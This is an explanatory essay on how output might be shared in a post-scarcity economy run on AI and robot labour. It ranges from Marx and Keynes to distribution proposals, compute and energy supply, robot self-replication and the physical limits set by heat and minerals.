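# Post-scarcity economies under abundant AI labour: how the output could be shared, and what limits it

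## What post-scarcity means, and the terms of the debate

Post-scarcity is a condition in which everyone can have most goods and services, and producing them takes little or no human work. Writers have argued since at least the 1850s about what would happen to wages and property if machines did most of the production. AI has revived the argument because it can take over mental as well as physical work, and AI with capable robots might do nearly everything that employers now pay people for. Such an economy could produce far more than today's while paying few people a wage. Most people now get their share of the output through wages, so the question is how people would get a share without them.

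### Cheap goods, no work, no scarcity

The term "post-scarcity" covers at least three claims: that goods will become very cheap, that human work will become unnecessary, and that nothing will be scarce any more. Writers often fail to distinguish them, so evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for all three.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that "the price of many goods will eventually fall dramatically". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes this line in a critique of such promises. Taken alone, it is a forecast about prices, which can fall a long way while people go on working. A factory-made shirt costs very little by the standards of 1800, but garment workers still sew it. A product can also stay expensive when no human labour goes into making it. Robots might build a house without human builders, but the house could still be expensive because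 buyers would have to bid against each other for the land.

The claim that nothing will be scarce is much harder to defend. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that AI will supply information, design and analysis at very low cost per extra unit, but that land, energy, physical resources and human time will stay limited. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a theoretical survey by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), presents a model in which human work is unnecessary once AI can do every essential task. Scarce physical capital, which includes chips and robots, still limits growth in that model, and the share of income going to its owners rises towards 100%. The debate about sharing machine income therefore assumes that some scarcity remains, because if nothing were scarce, nobody could charge for a chip or a robot and there would be no such income to share.

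### Marx's notebooks

In 1858, Karl Marx imagined something close to a fully automated factory in a passage from his notebooks known as the *Fragment on Machines*. Machinery takes over the skilled part of the job, and the worker becomes its "watchman and regulator". Output then depends less on the hours people work than on the state of science and how well industry applies it. Marx saw a contradiction in capitalism, because each product needs less and less labour but wealth is still measured in labour time, so the hours saved become more work for profit. He thought they would become free time for everybody only once the workers took over the surplus themselves. He quotes an 1821 pamphlet that calls a nation truly wealthy when its people work six hours a day instead of twelve.

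Marx also distinguished machines from their ownership, noting that they would be just as useful if they stopped being capital. The technology alone therefore does not settle who should own it, and most proposals for sharing AI's output depend on that point. It is doubtful, though, that the passage represents Marx's settled view. *Marx against Marx*, a critical reading, calls it an odd work, inconsistent with the rest of his thought, and identifies its main theme as fixed capital, meaning durable equipment. Later admirers have instead valued it for the "general intellect", Marx's phrase for the social knowledge that machines embody.

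### Keynes's two forecasts

The British economist John Maynard Keynes put numbers on the idea in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Writing in a slump, he looked a hundred years past it and predicted a standard of life in "progressive countries" between four and eight times as high as in 1930. That takes growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. If there were no important wars and no important rise in population, humanity might by then have solved the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or at least have a solution in sight. (He set aside the wish to outdo one's neighbours, which he thought might be insatiable.)

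Keynes suggested the fifteen-hour week almost in passing. He thought most people would be unhappy with no work at all, so he proposed sharing out whatever was left in three-hour shifts. He did not calculate that the economy would need fifteen hours from each worker, although the proposal is remembered as that kind of forecast. He also warned of "technological unemployment", in which inventions save labour faster than employers find new uses for it, but he thought this would be temporary.

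Keynes was right about output. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, in *The 15-Hour Week* (2021), puts British output per person in 2011 at a little over five times its 1931 level. Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century* gives an American multiple of 7.3 by 2022, and Avenir Suisse's *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock* gives about six for Swiss real income per head.

He was wrong about hours. A fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year. In 2024 the average worker, part-timers included, put in 1,796 hours in the United States, 1,512 in Britain and 1,331 in Germany, according to OECD figures in JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026). JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute, warns against using the figures to rank countries, but they are suitable for comparisons over time. Between 1995 and 2024 annual hours fell by about 5 per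 cent in the United States and Britain and by 13 per cent in Germany. At that pace none of the three will get near 780 this century. Productivity grew enough to allow much shorter hours. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calculates that American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007. People, or their employers, took most of the gain as more output.

Economists disagree about why they did so, and the answer matters for any economy of abundance. Benjamin Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, mainly blames the distribution of income. The American full-time week shrank from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and the average week was just under 39 hours by 1970, after which it stopped shrinking. Growth in median family income slowed at about the same time, from 2.8 per cent a year between 1947 and 1973 to 0.3 per cent a year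 after that. The average American became as rich as Keynes expected, but at the growth rate for the whole period from 1947 to 2012, median family income would reach just over three and a half times its starting level in a century, which is below the bottom of Keynes's range.

Friedman's explanation fits the timing well, but it can't be the whole explanation. If slow income growth had kept people at work, those who did well should have cut their hours, and in Britain they did not. Crafts finds that highly educated men there spent more time in paid work in 2014 than in 1974. Other economists point to advertising, competition with the neighbours and new products that create new wants. Friedman accepts that habit and social pressure play some part.

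Crafts also partly defends Keynes by counting hours over a lifetime. A 20-year-old British man in 2011 could expect about 268,000 waking hours outside paid work, against 169,000 in 1931, a rise of 58 per cent and more than Crafts thinks Keynes would have predicted. But Crafts's own life-expectancy figures weaken this defence, because they imply that roughly 72,000 of the 99,000 extra hours come from living longer and only about 27,000 from working less. Most of the gain also comes in retirement, and saving for a long retirement is one reason to keep working full weeks before it.

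### Bookchin's wider meaning

In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971), the American anarchist Murray Bookchin argued that the technology for a post-scarcity society already existed, pointing to machines that make other machines and devices that calculate faster than people. He said humanity was on the "threshold" of such a society but had not crossed it because capitalism kept up toil and poverty that its own machines had made unnecessary. He counted the social relations that make people insecure as part of scarcity, so post-scarcity required not only abundant goods but also a free way of living, with no private property or state, goods shared according to need, and far less work.

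Bookchin had a point, since a country can be rich on average and leave many of its people insecure. But if post-scarcity means by definition that everyone shares in the output, the definition already assumes the answer to whether abundance would lead to sharing. The narrower definition, based on goods and the human work needed to produce them, leaves that question open.

### Terms for the machines and the money

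Transformative AI is AI that, together with robots, can do essentially all economically valuable work. Growiec and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, which requires machines to do every such task better than people. A bakery run this way would have no people baking, driving the van or doing the accounts. Whether machines can do all the work matters because, in their model, workers keep a stable share of income in the long run if some essential tasks still need people, however good AI becomes at the rest.

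Compute is the processing capacity of the chips that companies use to train and run AI. Each chatbot answer takes up time on chips in a data centre.

The labour share is the part of total income that pays for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets. Suppose a bakery has £100,000 left in a year after paying for flour and electricity. If £65,000 goes to the workers as wages and £35,000 goes to the owner of the shop and ovens, the labour share is 65 per cent and the capital share is 35 per cent. Economists calculate the same split for whole countries. Chips and robots are assets, so the income they earn for their owners is part of the capital share.

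A normal return is the profit an investor needs before making an investment, and rent is anything above that. Someone who spends £50,000 on an ice-cream van might want at least 6 per cent a year, or £3,000, because the money could earn about that elsewhere. If the van has the only licence for a crowded beach and clears £10,000, then £3,000 is the normal return and £7,000 is rent. The owner would keep the van on the beach even after losing part of the £7,000 to a tax. (Usage varies: Growiec and colleagues write of "rents from capital" and mean capital income in general.)

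Four more terms describe ways for people to receive a share:

- Universal basic income (UBI): a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone.
- Universal basic services: necessities such as housing, food and transport that the state provides free.
- Universal basic capital (UBC): income-earning assets that every citizen receives and holds personally.
- Sovereign wealth fund: a state-owned pool of assets whose returns pay for services or dividends.

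In practice, people use these labels loosely. Ava Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, points out that "UBI" covers both a future in which robots do all the labour and humans receive the gains, and libertarian plans to replace the welfare state with a single payment. The most common version is a tax-funded cash transfer.

### From the machine to the household

In a highly automated economy the money would travel along a chain. Machines produce the goods, buyers pay the machines' owners, the state collects part of that income, and people receive it in some form. Growiec and colleagues write the result as an equation for a country's disposable income. Without the income that goes to foreign owners, which they subtract, it comes to:

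disposable income = (1 − τ_K) × capital income + (1 − τ_H) × wages + (1 − τ_AI) × income from AI services + T

Each τ is a tax rate, and T is the total that the state pays out in equal amounts to everyone. A single household's income can be added up the same way. A household that owns no machines and no AI company has only its wages and its share of T, so as wages shrink, its share of T becomes nearly all of its income.

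In a hypothetical country of 100 people, national income is £10 million and labour's share is 60 per cent, so wages average £60,000 a person. Ten of the people own all the machines. Transformative AI then triples income to £30 million, and labour's share falls to 5 per cent. Wages now average £15,000, and the ten owners collect £28.5 million between them. If the state taxes this income at 30 per cent and divides the revenue equally, each person receives £85,500. Someone who owns no machines and earns the average wage then has £100,500, up from £60,000. Without the tax, that person would have £15,000, even though national income has tripled. The calculation assumes that the owners pay the tax, stay in the country and keep building machines.

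The proposals act at different stages, from who owns capital to what people receive. Universal basic capital makes citizens owners, so some of the income goes straight to them and the state has less to collect. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state an owner. UBI and free services concern what people receive, and both need funding from an earlier stage. The categories overlap here too. Growiec and colleagues, for example, count a public fund that invests in AI companies and distributes the returns to the population as a variant of UBI.

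Any step in the chain can fail even if the others work. The owners may live in another country, the tax may not cover the income, or a government may stop paying people whose work it no longer needs. The machines must also first be built in large numbers and have enough power to run.

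## Chips and electricity: how much AI labour can be supplied

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a job in many steps, such as finding and fixing a software fault. While it runs, it occupies part of a chip, which draws power. The supply of AI labour therefore depends on how many chips there are, how much electricity reaches them and how much work a model can do on each one.

### From the power station to the finished task

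Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand. Steady growth between those figures would be 14 per cent a year, which would put 2026 at around 555 TWh. The world's power stations can supply that total. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts that demand from all users will grow by 3.6 per cent in 2026, and data centres are a small part of it. Getting new plants where and when developers want them is harder. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) includes turbines in a chart of bottlenecks whose scale runs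 to six years.

The IET, a British engineering institution, reports that 140 proposed data centres in Britain could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. Developers will probably never build many of them, but grid companies still have to work out which ones are serious. Some American developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by burning gas on site. They need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses to get a reliable supply, and they still have to wait for gas turbines. The IEA thinks data centres may have around 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plant by 2030. Because some of that capacity would be spare, it would support a smaller load.

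The data centre itself can be built quickly by comparison. Sites designed for AI more than tripled their total capacity in 18 months, or about doubled it every year. Their load is hard for a grid to handle because it can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, and operators are adding batteries to smooth it. The sites are also expensive. Capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another 75 per cent in 2026, which is too much for the companies to fund from their own balance sheets.

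The supply of chips has grown fastest of all. Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). On that trend it would be near 50 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI bases its estimates on company revenues and analysts' reports, and says in *AI Chip Sales* that most of its ranges span about a factor of two. It also counts chips when they are delivered, before data centres switch them on. A shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need will probably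 last until at least the end of 2027, so the trend may already be hard to sustain.

New chips can run an existing model as soon as they are working, but training a better model on them takes longer. Alderson (2025) guesses in *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* that it takes at least six months from installation. Once training ends, the company can copy the model onto as many suitable chips as it has, so one training run can supply millions of AI workers. Nobody counts the tasks they finish worldwide. The nearest figures come from the major model providers, which reported that active users tripled and revenue quintupled over a year.

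These growth rates can't all continue. AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects their use to triple between 2025 and 2030, or about 25 per cent a year. If chip capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year while electricity use grew at that projected rate, computing per watt would have to rise about 2.6-fold every year. Otherwise, either chip growth must slow or AI must use far more power than the IEA projects. Slower chip growth looks more likely, at least until 2030. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year already and thinks a faster build-out would need dramatic economic changes.

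### How many agents a gigawatt can run

Take a data centre that draws 1 GW in total, cooling included. Three assumptions turn that into a number of agents:

- Half of the power runs agents. The other half trains models, serves other users or goes unused.
- Each task takes 50 watt-hours (Wh), including the data centre's overheads. Kauf's chart of energy per agentic query runs to 60 Wh, against 0.4 Wh on the chart for simple text.
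- Each agent finishes ten such tasks an hour, one after another.

An agent then draws 50 × 10 = 500 watts on average. Half a gigawatt is 500 million watts, so the data centre can run a million agents continuously.

Chip counts give a rough check on this. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, after multiplying the chips' own power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. (The Decoder's figure for about the same stock is "over 10 gigawatts", which seems to leave out the overheads.) Epoch's figure works out at around half a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. If half of them run agents, four agents would share each of those chips, which is plausible because a chip normally serves several users at once.

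The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the other two as they were.

| Assumption | Range tried | Agents per gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of power that runs agents | 30% to 80% | 600,000 to 1.6 million |
| Tasks per agent per hour | 20 down to 5 | 500,000 to 2 million |
| Energy per task | 600 Wh down to 30 Wh | 83,000 to 1.7 million |

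Energy per task matters most, with a twentyfold range from 30 to 600 Wh. This range is based on the IEA's statement that demanding uses can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. If simple text takes 0.3 Wh, 30 Wh is a hundred times as much and 600 Wh is two thousand times. But a heavier task may also take longer. If a 600 Wh task takes twelve times as long as a 50 Wh one, the data centre still runs a million agents, but they finish a twelfth as many tasks. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to output unless the size of the task is known.

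An agent can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American worker puts in 1,796. If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a person's, a million agents would match about 4.9 million workers. All the chips sold as of 2025, if they ran agents year-round, would match about 146 million workers, or 12 million if each task used 600 Wh. Treating the hours as equal is generous, since people still have to correct agents' mistakes, and agents can do physical work only through robots. But even the lower figure is as large as some countries' entire workforces.

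### Getting more work from the same chips

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods or better data let a developer reach the same capability with less computing. To measure it, researchers need a common scale for models of different ages, because tests that stretched the old ones are too easy for the new. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale from 1,324 scores that 179 models achieved on 38 tests. They assumed that:

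score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ keeps the score between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. If there were also 3.3 times as many chips, the combined effect on training would be like having twenty times as many.

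Progress may have sped up since then. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's published figures to calculate that the company's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also lower the loss, so efficiency may account for only part of the change.

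Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives similar evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capability in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had assumed. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, adds Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a training run. If so, a cap on the size of single training runs would do little to hold back AI labour.

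Small experiments give a much lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, which may explain much of the gap. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help little in small runs and a lot in large ones, so a company short of chips would also lose some of the efficiency gains.

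The search for better methods also requires chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, ten times as many researchers, human or AI, with the same chips would make progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, for much the same reason.

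Cheaper training doesn't necessarily make the work cheaper, either. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining loss, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on a capability index. The gain came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. OpenAI used it to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, which takes chip time on every question.

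However, the IEA says that software and hardware together have recently cut the energy used for a fixed kind of task by at least a factor of ten a year. Another year at that rate would bring the 50 Wh task down to 5 Wh and let the same gigawatt run ten million agents, a faster increase than any power company could achieve by adding capacity.

### Whether cheaper AI work needs more compute or less

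If each task takes a tenth of the chips and power it did before, total use falls as long as people run fewer than ten times as many tasks, and rises if they run more. The second outcome is known as the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal. It happens when a service becomes cheaper and people buy so much more of it that total use goes up.

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity use per AI task was falling rapidly while total use by AI-focused data centres rose sharply. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025, and running models took a constant share of a total that rose by 50 per cent, then AI did about fifteen times as much work, measured in tasks of a fixed kind. Some of that growth came from better models, wider adoption and companies building capacity ahead of sales, rather than from lower costs. Efficiency savings have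 not led to a net fall in demand so far, but these figures can't show how much demand would have grown without them.

The argument that efficiency saves electricity does hold for some uses. If AI answered every conventional internet search with simple text, it would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres consume. Kauf calculates that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Because people have limited time to read, using less electricity per word will eventually reduce the total used for text.

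Agents don't face that limit, because most of what they produce is for other programs or goes straight into a finished job. A company will keep adding them as long as the extra work is worth more than it costs. If AI could do most paid jobs, there would be a lot of such work, and cheaper AI would very probably raise total demand for compute for years. Slow construction would limit actual use in the meantime, and the unmet demand would raise the price of compute.

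### Towns that refuse data centres

A developer with money, chips and a place in the grid queue still needs permission to build. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won one of them, in Harwood, North Dakota. Everywhere else, voters banned construction or stopped all the planned projects. Overall, 77 per cent voted against data centres. Citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures.

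Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns, and Mahoney adds pollution and water. According to the IEA, a large new customer can raise electricity prices where supply is tight, but can lower them where a grid has spare capacity, because it spreads the fixed costs over more sales. Regulators can also charge data centres for the grid upgrades they cause. Developers seldom build far from people. Kauf counts 19 of the 21 big AI sites under construction in the United States as within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

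A few dozen local bans will mostly send projects to other towns, with some delay. A state-wide pause would be harder to avoid, and Texas may be the state to watch. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Gina Hinojosa, now the governor-elect, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. James Talarico, the senator-elect, wants to end the sales-tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. A local organiser told Ruddock that rural voters resented hearing there was no money for schools while billions went to data centres. That objection is about who gains from data centres, so a developer that shared more of the proceeds with its neighbours might find it easier to build.

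## Robots and factories: how fast physical production could grow and where it stops

AI agents in a data centre can design a house, but they can't build one. Suppose a house costs £300,000 to build, excluding land: £30,000 for architects, engineers and office staff, £120,000 for workers on site, and £150,000 for materials and equipment. If AI did the office work for free, the house would still cost £270,000. Robots that could lay bricks and run cables would save much of the £120,000. The bricks and cables would get much cheaper only if machines also ran the quarries, kilns, copper mines and power stations used to produce them. Food has the same problem, since AI can advise farmers on when to plant, but people or machines still have to drive the tractors, make the fertiliser and pick the fruit.

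### Robots in late 2026

The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Most suit work that hardly varies, because engineers have had to program each motion in advance. The stock grew by 9 per cent in 2025 and would double in eight years at that rate. The federation expects yearly installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, which is steady growth of about 7 per cent a year. Service robots are spreading faster. According to a separate count by the International Federation of Robotics (2026), makers shipped almost 250,000 to businesses in 2025, up 24 per cent, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

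Humanoid robots might take over jobs designed for the human body. Makers are shipping several times as many as a year ago, but estimates of the number vary widely. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives 19,100 from one research firm, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a trade alliance that counted only Chinese makers. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000 (Liao, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Different definitions of a humanoid may explain part of the gap. Counterpoint's count for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September (Eastmoney, 2026, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*).

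The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one (Binder, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). The largest maker, AgiBot, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and took in nearly $300 million (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). That is about $31,000 per robot, or less if AgiBot also sold other things.

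Price matters less than what the robots can do and how long they last. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth in humanoid robots to parks, shops and public venues. An AgiBot robot, for example, has demonstrated a tea ceremony at a theme park. In factories, humanoids are mostly on trial lines. Robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Picking up an unfamiliar object without crushing it is much harder, because it takes the right amount of force and robot hands have far less sense of touch than human ones.

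In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether robots are limited more by their control software or their hardware. Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks the main limit is the software, which is improving fast. There is good evidence for her view, because people have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s and, more recently, to perform surgery. A machine with a competent controller can evidently do skilled work, but these machines are expensive and are used where no person can go. Lee, a journalist, points to durability. As an illustration rather than a measurement, he describes a typical prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. Even a $13,500 robot would be expensive to use if its elbow motor wore out every week.

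That motor is part of an actuator, the unit that moves a joint. The strongest compact motors use rare-earth magnets, and magnets that must stay strong when hot contain 2 to 4 per cent dysprosium, which comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. The clays hold little dysprosium, and Binder estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* that a large expansion would mean processing 50 to 100 tonnes of rare-earth material for each tonne of dysprosium obtained. Ferrite magnets avoid this problem but store only about a tenth of the magnetic energy, so the motors would be bulkier. Batteries look easier to supply, because known lithium reserves would last about 125 years at the present rate of mining and one common type of battery contains no cobalt.

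### How robots could build robots

A company that doubles its machines today also needs more people to run them, and nobody can manufacture people. If robots could do all the work in mines, factories and building sites, an economy could produce its own workforce and put the output back into producing more. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, call this an "industrial explosion" in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), and expect three stages:

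1. AI directs human workers, who no longer need much training. Physical output might rise about tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers, and robot factories copy themselves about once a year using present-day physical technology.
3. Machines built at the molecular scale copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living cells do.

The second stage is the one with figures from existing industry behind it. Binder derives a doubling time from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. If the economy reinvests everything it makes, the tables give an equation:

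(I − A − D)x = λBx

The vector x lists the output of every industry, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the materials and parts used up, D gives the equipment that wears out, and B gives the equipment and buildings needed. The left side is the output that remains for expansion. The largest growth rate λ that solves the equation is the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together. At that rate, the economy doubles every 0.69/λ years.

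Suppose a single industry produces $100 of goods a year, uses up $50 of materials and loses $10 to wear on its machines. That leaves $40 for new capital. If the industry needs $80 of capital to make $100 of goods a year, λ is 40/80, or 0.5, and the industry doubles in size in about 1.4 years.

Binder's full calculation covers 398 industries as they were in 2017, with robots and AI computing replacing workers. It assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, that mining needs twice as much equipment as it does now, and that new machines become useful after a month and new buildings after six months.

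| How hard factories run | Share of output reinvested | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At wartime-emergency level | All | 1.2 years |
| Every hour of the week | All | 9 months |
| At wartime-emergency level | Part, the rest consumed | 2.2 years |
| Every hour of the week | Part, the rest consumed | 1.2 years |

The price of robots hardly affects these results, because a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Energy matters much more. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder calculates that solar power takes about 1.6 years to produce enough energy to replace itself, counting all inputs. An economy that ran on such panels could grow no faster than the inverse of that time, about 0.64 a year. Binder also sketches thin panels that last one year instead of twenty-five but generate the energy used to make them in about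 ten days, which would let the power supply double in weeks. That design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and Binder accepts that chips and robots could be slower to expand than energy because of their long supply chains.

Even on Binder's figures, total output would take several years to double for the first time, because the present economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool makers. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Meanwhile, investors would outbid households for machinery and builders, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper.

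Doubling every year or two would be far faster than ordinary growth of a few per cent a year, but growth has sped up before. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, by the economist Robin Hanson, notes that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. Two past accelerations aren't enough to predict a third, but they weaken the argument that growth must stay as it is because it always has.

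All these doubling times depend on machines being able to do the work without people, and Lee gives that less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years.

### What could slow the doublings

Some jobs may resist automation for a long time. Binder argues that this matters less than it seems, because if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That works only if the freed workers can do the remaining task and are where it has to be done. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, where whoever does the last 1 per cent of the work has to be on site. Lee thinks millions of such jobs may be scattered across mining, logging and cable repair.

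Much of the knowledge that keeps chip factories running is in the heads of experienced staff, and Lee suspects that newcomers with only the machines and textbooks might need decades to restart them. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error. Neither has a test to support their view. Lee's better evidence is a small delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still hasn't. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or more affordable robots.

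Long construction delays slow growth without stopping it, and their effect is easier to calculate. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder's six-month wait corresponds to about a year of building, because materials arrive throughout the job and sit for half that time on average. If construction took four years, a rough calculation by the same method gives a doubling time of about 1.7 years instead of 1.2.

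Regulation could slow growth more, as the votes against data centres suggest. Binder thinks a permanent halt is unlikely, because a country that allowed the robots would soon outproduce one that refused them. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the output. But governments have restricted profitable technologies before, and a limit that most large producers accepted could hold growth down for a long time.

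Returns from mining fall as the economy grows, but only modestly at first. Copper miners worked ore of about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and work about 0.5 per cent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would mean mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that ore for an economy five times the present size would contain 0.25 per cent copper, and that each tonne of copper would need twice the mining equipment. Below about 0.1 per cent, the metal is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 times the energy or more. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron is plentiful. Oil would run short within a few doublings of the economy, and Binder expects the switch to other energy to lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

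### From one million robots to 3.5 billion

Suppose a million robots, each doing the work of one person, are in use at the start of 2030. Matching 3.5 billion workers would take about 11.8 doublings (log₂ 3,500).

| Doubling time | Robots after ten years | Years to 3.5 billion | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1 billion | 12 | 2041 |
| 3 years | 10 million | 35 | 2065 |
| 6 years | 3.2 million | 71 | 2100 |

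The starting number of robots matters much less than how fast it doubles. If each robot worked around the clock and did the work of four people, the economy would need two fewer doublings, which would save two years in the fastest case and twelve in the slowest. Half of all the robots would be built during the last doubling, so in the fastest case factories would have to make about 1.75 billion robots in the final year.

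Short robot working lives are a bigger drag when growth is slow. If a fifth of robots wear out each year, an economy with 100 robots must build 20 a year just to replace them. Those replacements are a sixth of the 120 robots it must build to double its stock in one year, but just over 60% of the 32 or so it must build in the first year to double its stock in six. Lee's concern about durability therefore matters most in the early years, when production is still small and robots break often.

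### Heat, land and minerals

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives human energy use as about 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 terawatts (TW). Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight. One per cent of that is 1,200 TW, or sixty times present energy use, so six doublings of energy use would slightly exceed it.

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether or not producing it releases carbon. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming with a formula that can be written as:

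ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^¼ − 1]

Q is the waste heat, F is the absorbed sunlight and T₀ is Earth's average surface temperature, about 288 kelvin. When Q is 1 per cent of F, the formula gives about 0.7°C of warming. The true figure is probably higher. When Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions, it gave 0.36°C and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. Waste heat at 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight would also add about 2.4 watts per square metre, slightly less than the 2.7 they give for today's human-caused greenhouse effect, which has already warmed the planet by more than a degree.

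Four further doublings would bring warming of about 11°C by the same formula, so growth in energy use on Earth has to stop by around that point. At the average growth rate since 1964, about 2.1 per cent a year, the first six doublings would take some 190 years. At 15 per cent, the recent growth rate of AI's power demand, they would take under 30 years. If energy use doubled every year, they would take six years.

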